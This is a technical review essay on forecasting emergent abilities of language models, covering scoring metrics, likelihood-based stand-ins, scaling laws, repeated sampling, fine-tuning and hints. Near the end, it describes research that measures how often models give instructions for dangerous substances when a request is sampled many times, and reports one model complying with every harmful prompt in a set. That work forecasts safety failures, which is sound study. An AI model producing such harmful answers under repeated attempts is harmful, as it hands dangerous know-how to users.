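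*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, according to Schaeffer's own page. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reported it under the headline *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), without the question mark. Schaeffer and his co-authors were more careful, writing that nothing in the paper should lead readers to think language models cannot have emergent abilities, and that some abilities might genuinely appear abruptly while others only seem to.

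### Partial credit and its limits

Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 paper, replied to this and similar criticisms in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argues that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants exactly 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and would be weak evidence of whether the model can add.

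Edit distance can be a particularly odd way to score arithmetic. In an example from Berti and colleagues, a model answers 2724 instead of 9724. Only one digit is wrong, so the model gets a good score for an answer that is off by 7,000.

These complaints are fair when partial credit is used to judge a model's usefulness, but a forecaster needs it to rise before success does and to help predict when success will follow. Wei accepts this, and writes that a smooth substitute metric would be very significant if it made exact-match scores predictable. When he wrote, he had seen no substantial evidence that it did. Researchers have since tested likelihood for this purpose.

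Another reply is that some jumps remain when testers give partial credit. Wei and colleagues rescored three BIG-bench tasks with several such measures, including BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the wording of an answer with a reference answer. Performance still rose sharply in each case. But Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU and ROUGE can produce sharp jumps themselves. BLEU looks for matching runs of one, two, three and four words and multiplies the four results together, so in its standard form it gives zero to a perfect three-word answer, which contains no run of four. A score that gives some credit for near misses therefore need not rise in proportion to the number of correct tokens.

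Sudden changes in loss are harder to attribute to the scoring rule. On the phonetic spelling task, Wei points to a large kink in the loss at about the scale where the conventional score starts to rise sharply. The 2022 paper reports a similar "elbow" for all three written-answer tasks whose loss it examined. The mathematical model assumes that loss changes smoothly, so it does not explain these kinks.

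Wei's other example is a set of tasks on which performance worsens over several model sizes and then improves sharply. The formula p^L can make a steady rise look sudden, but it cannot turn a steady rise into a fall followed by a rise. Something about how the models approach those tasks must therefore change direction, whatever the scoring rule.

### When errors come together

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, but use it because the results look roughly right. How much this matters depends on how a model's errors are distributed.

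If a model gets half of all digits right on five-digit answers and its errors are independent, it gives a perfect answer 3.1% of the time. If it has instead learned a method that gets every digit right on half of the questions, and it gets every digit wrong on the rest, its exact-match score is 50%. In both cases it gets half of all digits right, and the expected number of wrong digits per answer is 2.5.

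For a model like this one, exact match equals the share of questions it can do, so the scoring rule does not change the shape of the curve. If exact match jumps from one model to the next, that share must have jumped too.

Success can also be rarer than the formula implies when errors are concentrated in one digit. A model that always gets four of the five digits right, but has only a 10% chance of guessing the fifth, gets 82% of digits right on average. The formula predicts an exact-match score of 37% (0.82⁵), but the true score is 10%. If larger models always get the fifth digit right, exact match rises from 10% to 100%, while average accuracy per digit rises only from 82% to 100%.

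Evaluators can check whether errors on different digits are independent by measuring accuracy on each digit and how often errors occur together, which takes little extra work in arithmetic. GPT-3's accuracy on sums fell roughly geometrically with answer length, which suggests that independence was a tolerable approximation there. There is less reason to expect independence on a task where an early misunderstanding makes everything after it wrong.

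### What smooth likelihood implies about a model

In the 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues also plotted the loss on the right answers, a direct measure of likelihood, for six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped. They said in advance that if loss stayed flat while accuracy was at chance, the small models weren't getting better, but if loss improved, they were getting better in a way that accuracy could not show. Loss improved on all six tasks while accuracy was still at chance.

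People who worried that dangerous abilities might appear without warning argued online that year about whether this was reassuring. Some thought that the smooth change in likelihood was good evidence of smooth change inside the model, and that the abruptness came from the model's behaviour or from the test. Likelihood and accuracy were measured on the same questions, so one gradual improvement probably explained both. If a model's preference for the right answer grows steadily, accuracy should rise quickly once that preference is large compared with the random variation between questions. Anyone who wants to extrapolate should therefore track that preference.

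Their opponents asked which point on the smooth line marked the jump, and no one could answer. They also complained that the evidence was selective, because readers saw likelihood curves only for tasks that had jumped, not for tasks that stayed flat. This complaint applies to the loss analysis in the 2022 paper, which covered only emergent tasks. If likelihood improved just as smoothly on the 45 flat tasks, no one could have told from the curves alone which tasks were about to jump. Smooth likelihood would then be a sign only of general improvement in the model, which was already known.

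Researchers also disagreed about whether a smooth measurement rules out a sudden internal change. Some had found that while small language models train, a mechanism for continuing repeated patterns forms over a short period and barely changes the overall loss. The reply was that overall loss is a poor guide to any one task, whereas the curves for the six BIG-bench tasks plotted likelihood on the same questions that showed the jump. This is a good reply for those six tasks, but on parity a model can make progress that doesn't show even in the loss on the task itself.

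A fairly simple test could settle whether smooth changes in likelihood are useful for predicting large models' scores. A forecaster would be given the scoring rule and the small models' likelihoods on each question, then predict the large models' scores without seeing them. Close predictions would show that the likelihoods are useful. One participant in the debate proposed this test and expected the forecaster to succeed. At the time, both sides were relying on how the curves looked.

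Another difficulty is that the likelihood of wrong answers can rise too. Suppose a small model knows nothing about the answers to a set of two-option questions, but gives 99% to one option and 1% to the other each time, and picks the right one half the time. The average log-likelihood of the right answer is the mean of ln 0.99 and ln 0.01, or about −2.31. A larger model that has learned only to be less confident gives 50% to each option, which raises the average to about −0.69. This is a large improvement in loss, but accuracy is still 50%, and the larger model knows no more about the answers than the smaller one.

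Wei and colleagues found that the log-likelihoods of right and wrong answers moved together over a wide range of model sizes on the three multiple-choice tasks they examined. They attributed this to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. The two log-likelihoods diverged at about the scale where accuracy rose. A forecaster could track the gap between them to avoid being misled by their shared movement, but on these tasks the gap seems to have given little or no advance warning.

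### Jumps under continuous measures

Since 2023, several groups have looked for jumps using measures without a built-in step. Berti and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Du and colleagues that tested models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on two multiple-choice exams, one in English and one in Chinese. The jumps persisted under both the Brier score and the probability models gave the right option. This conflicts with Schaeffer and colleagues' Brier score results for LaMDA, but the models and tasks differ, so both results may be correct.

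Gu and colleagues (2025) provide more telling evidence because they controlled what the models had to learn. According to Berti and colleagues, Gu's team mixed invented biographies into a much larger body of web text. Below a certain share of biographies, a model memorised almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. Above that share, it began to learn them. The transition appeared in the loss on held-out text, so a pass-or-fail scoring rule cannot have created it. A similar transition occurred as model size increased.

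Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile some of the findings. According to Berti and colleagues, Zhao's team trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, identical except for their random starting points, on tasks such as counting and addition. Near the size at which the ability appears, the models fell into two clusters, one that had largely learned the task and one that had largely failed. The chance of landing in the successful cluster rose smoothly with size. A developer who trains only one model per size may get a failure followed by a success. The jump between those two models is real, and the clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous loss in a related experiment on language models.

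The smooth quantity is a probability across many training runs. Forecasters may be able to measure it in small models by training many of them. But the largest models are usually trained only once, and where both outcomes are likely, even a perfect theory could give forecasters only the odds.

Sun and Wang (2025) used the broadest data, covering thousands of publicly ranked models. According to Berti and colleagues' summary, none of the 12 benchmarks Sun and Wang studied showed the classic sharp transition. But pooling models from many developers would smooth the curve even if every model family improved suddenly. If one family acquires an ability at 7 billion parameters, another at 13 billion and another at 30 billion, the average across them climbs gradually.

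### Why a smooth score is not yet a forecast

Schaeffer and colleagues have shown that exact-match scores can rise sharply without a sharp change in the model. The scoring rule seems to account for much of the sharpness in GPT-3's arithmetic results. They predicted how a score would change if the tester changed the metric, the number of questions or the length of the answer, but they did not predict a larger model's score from the scores of smaller ones, which someone worried about the next model would need.

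Their formula does suggest how to try. Suppose a small model has a loss of 1.61 per token on the right answers, and a model with ten times the compute has a loss of 0.69. These losses correspond to p = 0.2 and p = 0.5. If every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, the forecast for five-token answers is:

| Compute | Loss per token | p | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
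| 1× (measured) | 1.61 | 0.20 | 0.03% |
| 10× (measured) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 3.1% |
| 100× (forecast) | 0.30 | 0.74 | 22% |
| 1,000× (forecast) | 0.13 | 0.88 | 53% |

A forecaster who had the losses and the right formula would expect the rise from almost nothing to 53%, but one who had only the smallest model's exact-match score would be surprised by it. However, the same two measurements fit a curve on which the loss can never fall below 0.3. That curve gives 12% at a hundred times the compute and 19% at a thousand times. Both curves are smooth, so the forecaster cannot use smoothness to choose between them. More small models would help, as would a reason to believe that the loss can reach zero.

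The threshold can also differ between families of models. Wei and colleagues count 14 BIG-bench tasks on which the PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. PaLM also used less training compute than either. They suggest that better data, with more code and more languages, and changes such as splitting numbers into separate digits may explain this. A formula that accurately predicted thresholds for LaMDA or GPT-3 would have put those 14 too high for PaLM.

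## Likelihood and loss as stand-ins for success

A model that fails every question still gives each correct answer some probability, and this probability often rises as models grow. A forecaster can extend that trend to a larger model and convert the result into a score, but the conversion is the difficult part. Raising the probability per token to the power of the answer's length works only if errors are independent, so researchers usually measure how probability and accuracy relate in real models.

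### Forecasting in two steps

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this two-step method in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, to predict how models with 7 and 13 billion parameters would do on eight multiple-choice tests. The two larger models took about 80 and 200 times as much compute to train as the small model that used the most. Training all 16 small models took about 1% of the compute used for the two larger ones.

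The method starts by predicting the task loss, which is the negative log-likelihood of the right answer divided by the answer's length in bytes:

task loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. Bhagia and colleagues fitted the constants separately for each test. They then converted task loss into accuracy with an S-curve:

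accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(loss − L₀)))

L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve and k sets the steepness (k is negative, because accuracy rises as loss falls). The constants a and b set the top and bottom. They fitted the curve to about 1,400 pairs of loss and accuracy values from versions of the small models saved during training. They also added an artificial pair, with a loss of zero and an accuracy of 100%, to prevent a poor fit on tests where the small models did badly.

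The forecasts were within 2 percentage points on four tests, including MMLU, a large set of exam questions. The average error over all eight tests was about 4 points, compared with over 30 points when the team predicted accuracy directly from model size and data.

These good results depended partly on how the team posed the questions. An evaluator can list the options and ask for a letter, or compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the written-out answers. Bhagia and colleagues used written-out answers because models learn to answer by letter only once they have several billion parameters, so the small models would have scored close to chance with letters.

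Chance-level scores leave the second step with almost nothing to fit. Suppose several small models have task losses between 2.0 and 1.6 on a four-option test and all score about 25%. The first step correctly predicts that a large model will reach a loss of 1.0. These three invented curves have the same steepness (k = −15) and differ only in their midpoint:

| Loss at the middle of the curve | Accuracy at a loss of 1.6 | Accuracy at a loss of 1.0 |
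|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 25.2% | 96% |
| 1.0 | 25.0% | 63% |
| 0.8 | 25.0% | 29% |

No ordinary test could distinguish these curves at a loss of 1.6. The artificial pair doesn't help tell them apart, because they all reach 100% at a loss of zero. The forecaster knows the large model's loss exactly but still cannot say whether the model will barely beat guessing or get nearly everything right.

One way around this is to use models that already succeed at the task. According to van Adrichem and colleagues, Held (2026) forecast the largest Delphi model's accuracy by fitting the second step, from loss to accuracy, to models from outside the series, because the whole Delphi ladder was at chance. This assumes that loss and accuracy are related in the same way in the outside models as in Delphi. It also requires an existing model that can do the task, so it can't help a developer whose next model would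 be the first to do it.

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) says that, by definition, researchers cannot study an emergent behaviour with models below the threshold where it starts to appear. This is correct for pass-or-fail results, but experiments are needed to determine whether likelihood can reveal anything below the threshold.

### From the probability of the right answer to a mark

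In their 2024 study of multiple-choice tests, Schaeffer and colleagues followed this conversion stage by stage, using five model families and 12 benchmarks. Turning the right option's log-likelihood into an ordinary probability did not weaken rank correlations, because it kept the models in the same order. The researchers then divided that probability by the total for the listed options, and the share of ARC Challenge questions on which scores closely tracked compute (a correlation above 0.75) fell from about 90% to 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlations further.

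The division does this damage because the probabilities of the wrong options change too. Here is an invented two-option question, answered by three models of increasing size:

| Model | Probability of right option | Probability of wrong option | Right option's share | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 56% | Right |
| Medium | 0.002 | 0.004 | 33% | Wrong |
| Large | 0.004 | 0.003 | 57% | Right |

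The probability of the right option doubles each time, so it is easy to forecast, but the answer is marked right, then wrong, then right again. In the real data, the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together. But among questions where the right option had the same probability, the probability of the wrong options could differ by several orders of magnitude.

The Brier score is continuous, but it does not solve this problem, because a smooth measure can be just as hard to forecast as a jumpy one. For the three models above it is 0.20, 0.44 and 0.18, so it changes direction when the mark does. Schaeffer and colleagues found that calculating the Brier score from the options' shares had little or no further effect on the correlations. The score removes the sudden step at the end of the marking, but the shares already depend on the wrong options.

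Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that shifts of probability between wrong options do not cancel out over a whole test, because a shift can change one mark without causing an opposite change elsewhere. This seems to conflict with Bhagia and colleagues' forecasts of MMLU, which were within 2 points. Those forecasts probably worked because the small and large models shared the same architecture and training data. The S-curve reflected how often the models chose wrong options at each level of loss, and that relationship apparently held as the models grew. When Bhagia and colleagues tried a task loss that took the wrong answers into account, their relative error on MMLU rose from about 1% to about 20%, which fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that the probabilities of wrong options are hard to extrapolate.

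Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that a forecaster could try to predict the probability a model assigns to every option on every question, but they leave open whether anyone can fit such trends accurately enough.

### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is a more convenient stand-in than task loss because developers already record it. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained over 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, regardless of their size and how much text they were trained on.

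On eight datasets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores rose. On MMLU and the Chinese exam, the Brier score improved before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options 25%.

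This result, which also held under continuous measures, was important in 2024, but it is less useful for forecasting. The 28 smaller models in the study, trained on up to 500 billion tokens, all stayed close to chance on the four hard datasets. Anyone who had only those models would have had no reason to predict a threshold of 2.2 rather than 2.0 or 1.5. Once a developer has seen one model cross the threshold, it can help predict when other models trained on the same data will cross it. It doesn't apply to other developers' models, since loss also depends on the training text and on how the software splits it into tokens.

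Scores may also stay flat because opposite changes cancel out. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* grouped questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions got worse and then better, while performance on easy questions got better, then worse, then steadily better. The two patterns initially offset each other, and the overall score rose sharply when performance on the easy questions began improving again. In such cases, plotting easy and hard questions separately would reveal changes that the average hides, though a forecaster would still have to predict the turning points.

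### How often the trends hold

*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) reported a regular relationship between loss and the average error over many tests. The 39% that Lourie and colleagues reported in 2025 comes from that project's data, where only 18 of 46 tasks followed the expected trend. On the rest, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, was too noisy to interpret, showed no trend or improved suddenly. Average error can be predictable even when performance on most of the tasks is not, but someone worried about a particular ability needs a forecast for that ability.

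The relationship between loss and task performance also depended on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, both groups performed equally well at a given loss when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models appeared much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a question-answering test, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training data appeared better.

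This study is limited because its 46 tasks come from a single project and a task counted as predictable only if it fitted one simple type of formula. Lourie and colleagues describe the laws as unreliable under current practice and accept that better methods might help.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. They think the intermediate loss is a mistake, and fit accuracy directly to compute:

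−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero, and C is training compute. If the right-hand side halved with every tenfold increase in compute, accuracy would rise from 1% to 10%, then 32%, then 56%. Exact match follows the same curve when errors are independent and the loss per token can fall to zero.

Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the direct formula on runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. Its predictions were off by an average of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for the two versions of the two-step method. The two-step curves often fit the small models better but still gave worse forecasts. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to errors in predicted loss, which grow when the S-curve converts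 loss into accuracy.

This contradicts Bhagia and colleagues, whose direct forecasts were far worse than their two-step ones. But the two teams used different formulas, and Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of 6.7, which is much easier than extrapolating by 80 or 200, as Bhagia and colleagues did. Krajewski and colleagues also kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed in that comparison. Neither result shows that one method is better in general.

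Krajewski and colleagues left out every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such results were noisy enough to distort the fit. They warn that extrapolation becomes reliable only above some amount of compute, which varies by task. A forecaster whose models score zero could not use their formula anyway, since zero has no logarithm. When the researchers trained a series of models only on C4, performance on code and mathematics stayed at chance at every scale they tried, so compute alone is not enough to predict an ability if the training data lacks the relevant material.

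Training after pretraining adds to the uncertainty. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected results for thousands of publicly available models and estimated the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of pretraining compute. They fitted this boundary to older models and tested it on newer ones. It was stable on four of six benchmarks but kept rising on hard mathematics problems. As developers' methods improved, models with the same pretraining compute became better at mathematics, so a conversion from compute to score that was accurate one year would have predicted scores that were too low the next.

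### What small experiments can show

Some failed predictions may be due to poorly trained small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this by varying hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that developers choose before training. They used models with 4 to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of one with 268 million. When they tried four combinations of settings at each model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 combinations a scaling law was visible, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

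A poorly tuned ladder of models can therefore make a predictable loss look unpredictable. But even with careful tuning, long extrapolations were not reliable. When the team fitted several scaling laws to separate samples of 128 runs per size, the laws agreed near the data but diverged further out, mainly because they gave very different estimates of the loss that no amount of scale can remove.

The 2026 study also distinguishes using loss to compare models from using it to predict when a model will first solve a problem. Models trained on the same data that reach equal loss have about equal abilities, even if their sizes and architectures differ, so researchers can use loss to tell which of two designs is better without knowing what either model will be able to do. The prediction requires knowing how loss relates to the ability to solve that problem, and the study offers no reliable way to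 extrapolate that relationship.

### Following an expert's solution

Generic loss covers mostly irrelevant text, and the likelihood of a final answer ignores how the model might reach it. Patel and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by scoring a model's predictions along a worked solution. The evaluator gives the model a problem and an expert's solution, and at each token records the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token, so the model doesn't have to generate any text. A model that could never solve the problem alone may still assign a high probability to the right step when given the earlier ones.

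The researchers computed ten measures from these probabilities, including the loss on the expert's token, its rank among the alternatives and how uncertain the model was. They combined each measure with eight ways of weighting the tokens, such as giving more weight to rare ones, for a total of 80 scores. The "experts" were three strong AI models, and the researchers kept their solutions even when the final answer was wrong.

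Patel and colleagues ranked the 18 reasoning models using a combination of the 80 scores. They fitted the combination to results on four benchmarks and tested it on the other two. The average rank correlation with the models' real performance was 0.81, against 0.36 for loss on ordinary web pages. The best single score, chosen in the same way, reached 0.54. Much of the improvement therefore came from fitting the combination, which required benchmark results from models that had already succeeded to different degrees. A correct ranking also doesn't show how many problems a model can solve, since the best of 18 models might solve 5% of them or 50%.

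In another experiment, closer to a real forecast, Patel and colleagues used the first 80,000 training steps of a 7-billion-parameter model to predict its accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The average error over ten tests was 2.4 percentage points with their scores, 5.9 with generic loss and 5.5 with compute. However, their method had the smallest error on only five of the ten tests, and on ARC Easy its error was 4.9 points, compared with 0.1 for generic loss.

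The ten multiple-choice tests were fairly easy, and all the results came from a single training run. The team showed that its scores on hard reasoning problems followed smooth curves during training and that these curves extrapolated well. The team did not use the curves to forecast when accuracy on those problems would rise, which remains the most promising untested use of the method.

A solution that depends on one unusual idea would be a hard test of whether loss can stand in for success. Suppose an expert's proof is 1,000 tokens long, and a model gives a probability of one in a million to the token that introduces the key idea and 95% to each of the others. Its average loss is 0.065. If the key token's probability rose to 50%, the average would fall to 0.052. But it would fall just as far if the key token stayed at one in a million and all the others rose from 95% to 96.3%. Giving more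 weight to rare or surprising tokens should help, if the evaluator can tell which of them matter.

### Answers that give no partial signal

Each method needs something from the task and something from the models:

| Method | Needed from the task | Needed from the models |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss, then accuracy | The right answer | Token probabilities and some scores above chance |
| Accuracy directly from compute | A marking rule | Several scores clearly above chance |
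| Threshold in pretraining loss | A marking rule | A comparable model that has crossed the threshold |
| Scores along an expert's solution | A worked solution | Probabilities for every next token, and benchmark results for choosing or combining the scores |

Developers can always obtain their own models' token probabilities, but outsiders often cannot because many companies provide only their models' output text. Worked solutions are common for school mathematics but scarce for unsolved problems.

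On a lock-like task, knowing the right answer and every token probability may not be enough to measure a model's progress. Suppose an evaluator encrypts a message with a random 128-bit key, written as 32 hexadecimal digits, and asks a model to find the key from the encrypted text. Unless the model can exploit a weakness in the cipher, the best it can do is give each of the 16 digits an equal chance. Its loss is then 2.77 per digit, and it guesses two of the 32 digits correctly on average. A model that knows a lot about cryptography does no better than one that knows only what a hexadecimal digit is.

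The loss might even mislead forecasters. A very weak model that spread its guesses evenly over a hundred characters would have a loss of 4.6 per digit. As larger models learned the format of a key, the loss would fall smoothly to 2.77 and stop there. A forecaster who extended the early trend would predict success, although no model had made any progress on the cipher. If a later model found a complete break, its loss could drop from 2.77 to almost zero without warning.

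If someone has already broken the cipher, a worked solution can restore some signal, because it contains ordinary reasoning that a model may follow better as it improves. An unbroken cipher has no worked solution, and neither did the NIST seeds until October 2026. Before then, an evaluator could only have written up the popular theory that the seeds were hashed phrases, and the models that scored best on that write-up would have been the ones that assigned the highest probability to the wrong answer.

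## Forecasting from repeated attempts, fine-tuning and hints

Forecasters who measure success directly don't have to convert likelihood into accuracy. They can give a weak model many attempts, train it on the task, or show it part of the solution, so that it succeeds often enough to measure.

### Counting rare successes

A model that scores zero on a thousand questions could have a success rate of one in 22,000 or one in 9 million. If an evaluator lets the model try each question 100 times, it will get four or five correct answers on average at the higher rate and almost certainly none at the lower one.

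The number of attempts needed grows as one divided by the success rate:

| Success rate | Average attempts to the first success | Attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one | Attempts for about 100 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 3 million | 100 million |

An estimate based on 100 successes is typically off by about 10%. Sampling a short answer a million times is affordable, but a single attempt at some safety tests costs thousands of dollars.

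Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, introduced a procedure called PassUntil that puts most of the attempts where they are needed. The evaluator samples answers to a question until r of them pass. If that takes K samples, the estimate is

success rate = r / K

The researchers set r to 1 or 2 and capped the number of samples per question, typically at 100,000. Easy questions finish quickly, which leaves more computing time for hard ones. Stopping at the first success biases the estimate upwards, because a lucky early success makes 1/K much too high. If the true rate is 0.1%, 1/K averages about 0.7%. Waiting for a second success and using (r − 1)/(K − 1) would remove the bias.

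Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and used all but the largest to predict how often the largest would solve the programming problems in HumanEval. They assumed that the success rate follows the same kind of curve that Krajewski and colleagues later fitted to accuracy, but with model size in place of compute:

success rate = e^(−c / N^α)

where N is the number of parameters. Fitting a separate curve to each problem, Hu and colleagues predicted a success rate of 5.987%, and the actual rate was 5.990%.

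The close match was probably partly luck. On models trained with a different mix of data, the same method was off by 3% of the true value on HumanEval and by 19% on a test of guessing film titles from emoji. The extrapolation was also short, since the largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next one and used about 2.6 times the compute. For problems that the small models hardly ever solved, Hu and colleagues had to use the loss on the correct answer instead, which they converted to a success rate using easier problems.

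Some tasks tested with PassUntil did not follow the formula. On five of eight tasks that required models to copy deliberately odd patterns, success rose faster with size than the formula allows, so a forecast from the smaller models would have been too low. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models still had no successes after 100,000 samples. Hu and colleagues ruled out multi-step reasoning as the cause of the acceleration by proving that if success on every step follows the formula, success on the whole chain can grow no faster than the formula allows. They suspect that larger models acquire a second, better way of doing the task. A curve that assumes two methods fitted the data well, but they did not look for the methods inside the models.

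### Why the average rises slowly

When researchers give a model many attempts at each problem in a set, the average success rate often follows a power law in the number of attempts k:

−log(pass@k) ≈ a / k^b

This is odd, because a model that solves a problem with probability p on each try fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference by the spread of difficulty between problems. Suppose a test has four problems, which a model solves on 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of tries. The average chance of solving a problem at least once is 19% with ten attempts, 43% with a hundred, 68% with a thousand and 91% with ten thousand. For each problem, this chance rises from near zero to near certainty as the number of attempts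 grows about a hundredfold, but the rises happen one after another, so the average climbs gradually.

They proved that, for large k, the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) for p near zero. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. An exception in earlier data supports this result. Llama 3 8B, a small chat model from Meta, complied with every one of a set of harmful prompts within the permitted number of attempts. It had no tail of prompts with success rates near zero, and its average rose faster than any power law.

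A forecaster therefore needs to know how many problems have success rates around one in a million to predict how a model would do with a million attempts. A few hundred samples are too few to measure this. Forecasters usually assume a shape for the distribution of success rates and fit it to the problems that the model sometimes solves. On simulated data, Schaeffer and colleagues found that this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the averages.

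Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that this approach still gave forecasts that were too low for large k, and that fitting a line sometimes predicted pass rates above 100%. They improved the forecasts by using a better statistical fit and making more attempts at the hardest problems. They could check their predictions only against 10,000 attempts per problem, so they couldn't measure success rates below one in 10,000. Their statistical model also assumes that every problem has some chance of success, so it will predict too many successes if the AI model has no chance of solving some of them.

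All of this concerns one model given more attempts. To predict how a larger model would perform, Krajewski and colleagues fitted HumanEval results to a formula that includes both training compute and the number of attempts. They fitted it on up to 32 attempts from models trained with less than 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Their predictions beyond those limits were off by 2.8 percentage points on average.

### Forecasting the worst of many requests

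*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to failures that appear only when very many people use a model. A developer might test a thousand requests for dangerous information and see only refusals, but the model will receive millions after release. Each refused request still has some probability p of producing a harmful answer, and the developer wants to predict the highest p among those millions.

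The method takes the ten test requests with the highest p and fits a straight line relating −log(−log p) to the logarithm of the number of requests. Suppose the highest p is 0.03% among 100 requests and 1.8% among 1,000, so that −log p falls from 8 to 4. If −log p halves with every further tenfold increase in requests, the highest p will be 14% among 10,000 requests and 37% among 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used 900 requests to forecast how likely the worst of 90,000 was to get the instructions, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Over a wider range of settings, 72% were that close, and about a third were too low, which is the more dangerous error.

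Most of these tests saved computation by calculating the probability of one fixed harmful text from the model's token probabilities instead of making repeated attempts. Real harmful answers can be worded in many ways. When the researchers sampled whole answers instead, they needed at least 100 for each of 10,000 requests. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) makes similar forecasts but uses less computation to estimate each request's risk.

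Jones and colleagues drew their test requests and their simulated deployment requests from the same source, so the study does not cover attackers who adapt to what works. It also holds the model fixed, so a developer can use it to anticipate problems with the model being tested but not with its successor.

### Training small models on the task

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict when models would first beat chance, using only models that had not yet done so. They described a task's scores with a bent line:

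score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

The score stays at the baseline B until pretraining loss falls below E, the point of emergence, and then rises with slope A. Fine-tuning models on examples of the task moved the point of emergence to weaker models with higher loss, and more examples moved it further.

That gave them a trend to extrapolate. They fine-tuned saved versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data D and fitted

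E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples that a model normally sees in its prompt. This predicted the point of emergence for models without fine-tuning, and they checked the prediction against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss.

To see how far ahead the method works, they repeated the forecast with weaker and weaker models until it failed:

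| Benchmark | Subject | Furthest successful forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 times the compute |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 1.9 times |

The GSM8K figure is slightly optimistic because a forecast that used stronger models narrowly failed. By comparison, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but those smaller models could already solve some of the problems.

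A margin of 0.1 in loss can also correspond to a large difference in model size. On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16%. Snell and colleagues predicted that emergence would require a loss about 0.15 lower, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has trained the larger LLaMA 2 models that would test this prediction.

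It is unclear why fine-tuning moves the bend. It may bring out an ability the model already has, or it may speed up learning that would otherwise need more pretraining. Snell and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. The method also needs training examples that help the model solve new problems. It would not work for guessing the combinations of locks, because the combination of one lock gives no information about another's.

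### Revealing part of the solution

Van Adrichem and colleagues' *Hinted Scaling Laws*, which came out of Stanford in November 2026, makes a benchmark easier by degrees. A hint level H of zero is the original benchmark, and higher levels give the model more help. The researchers tested three kinds of hint:

- Truncation shows the model the first part of a correct solution. At H = 0.3 it sees the first 30%.
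- Masking shows the whole solution with some words hidden at random. At H = 0.3 it sees 30% of the words.
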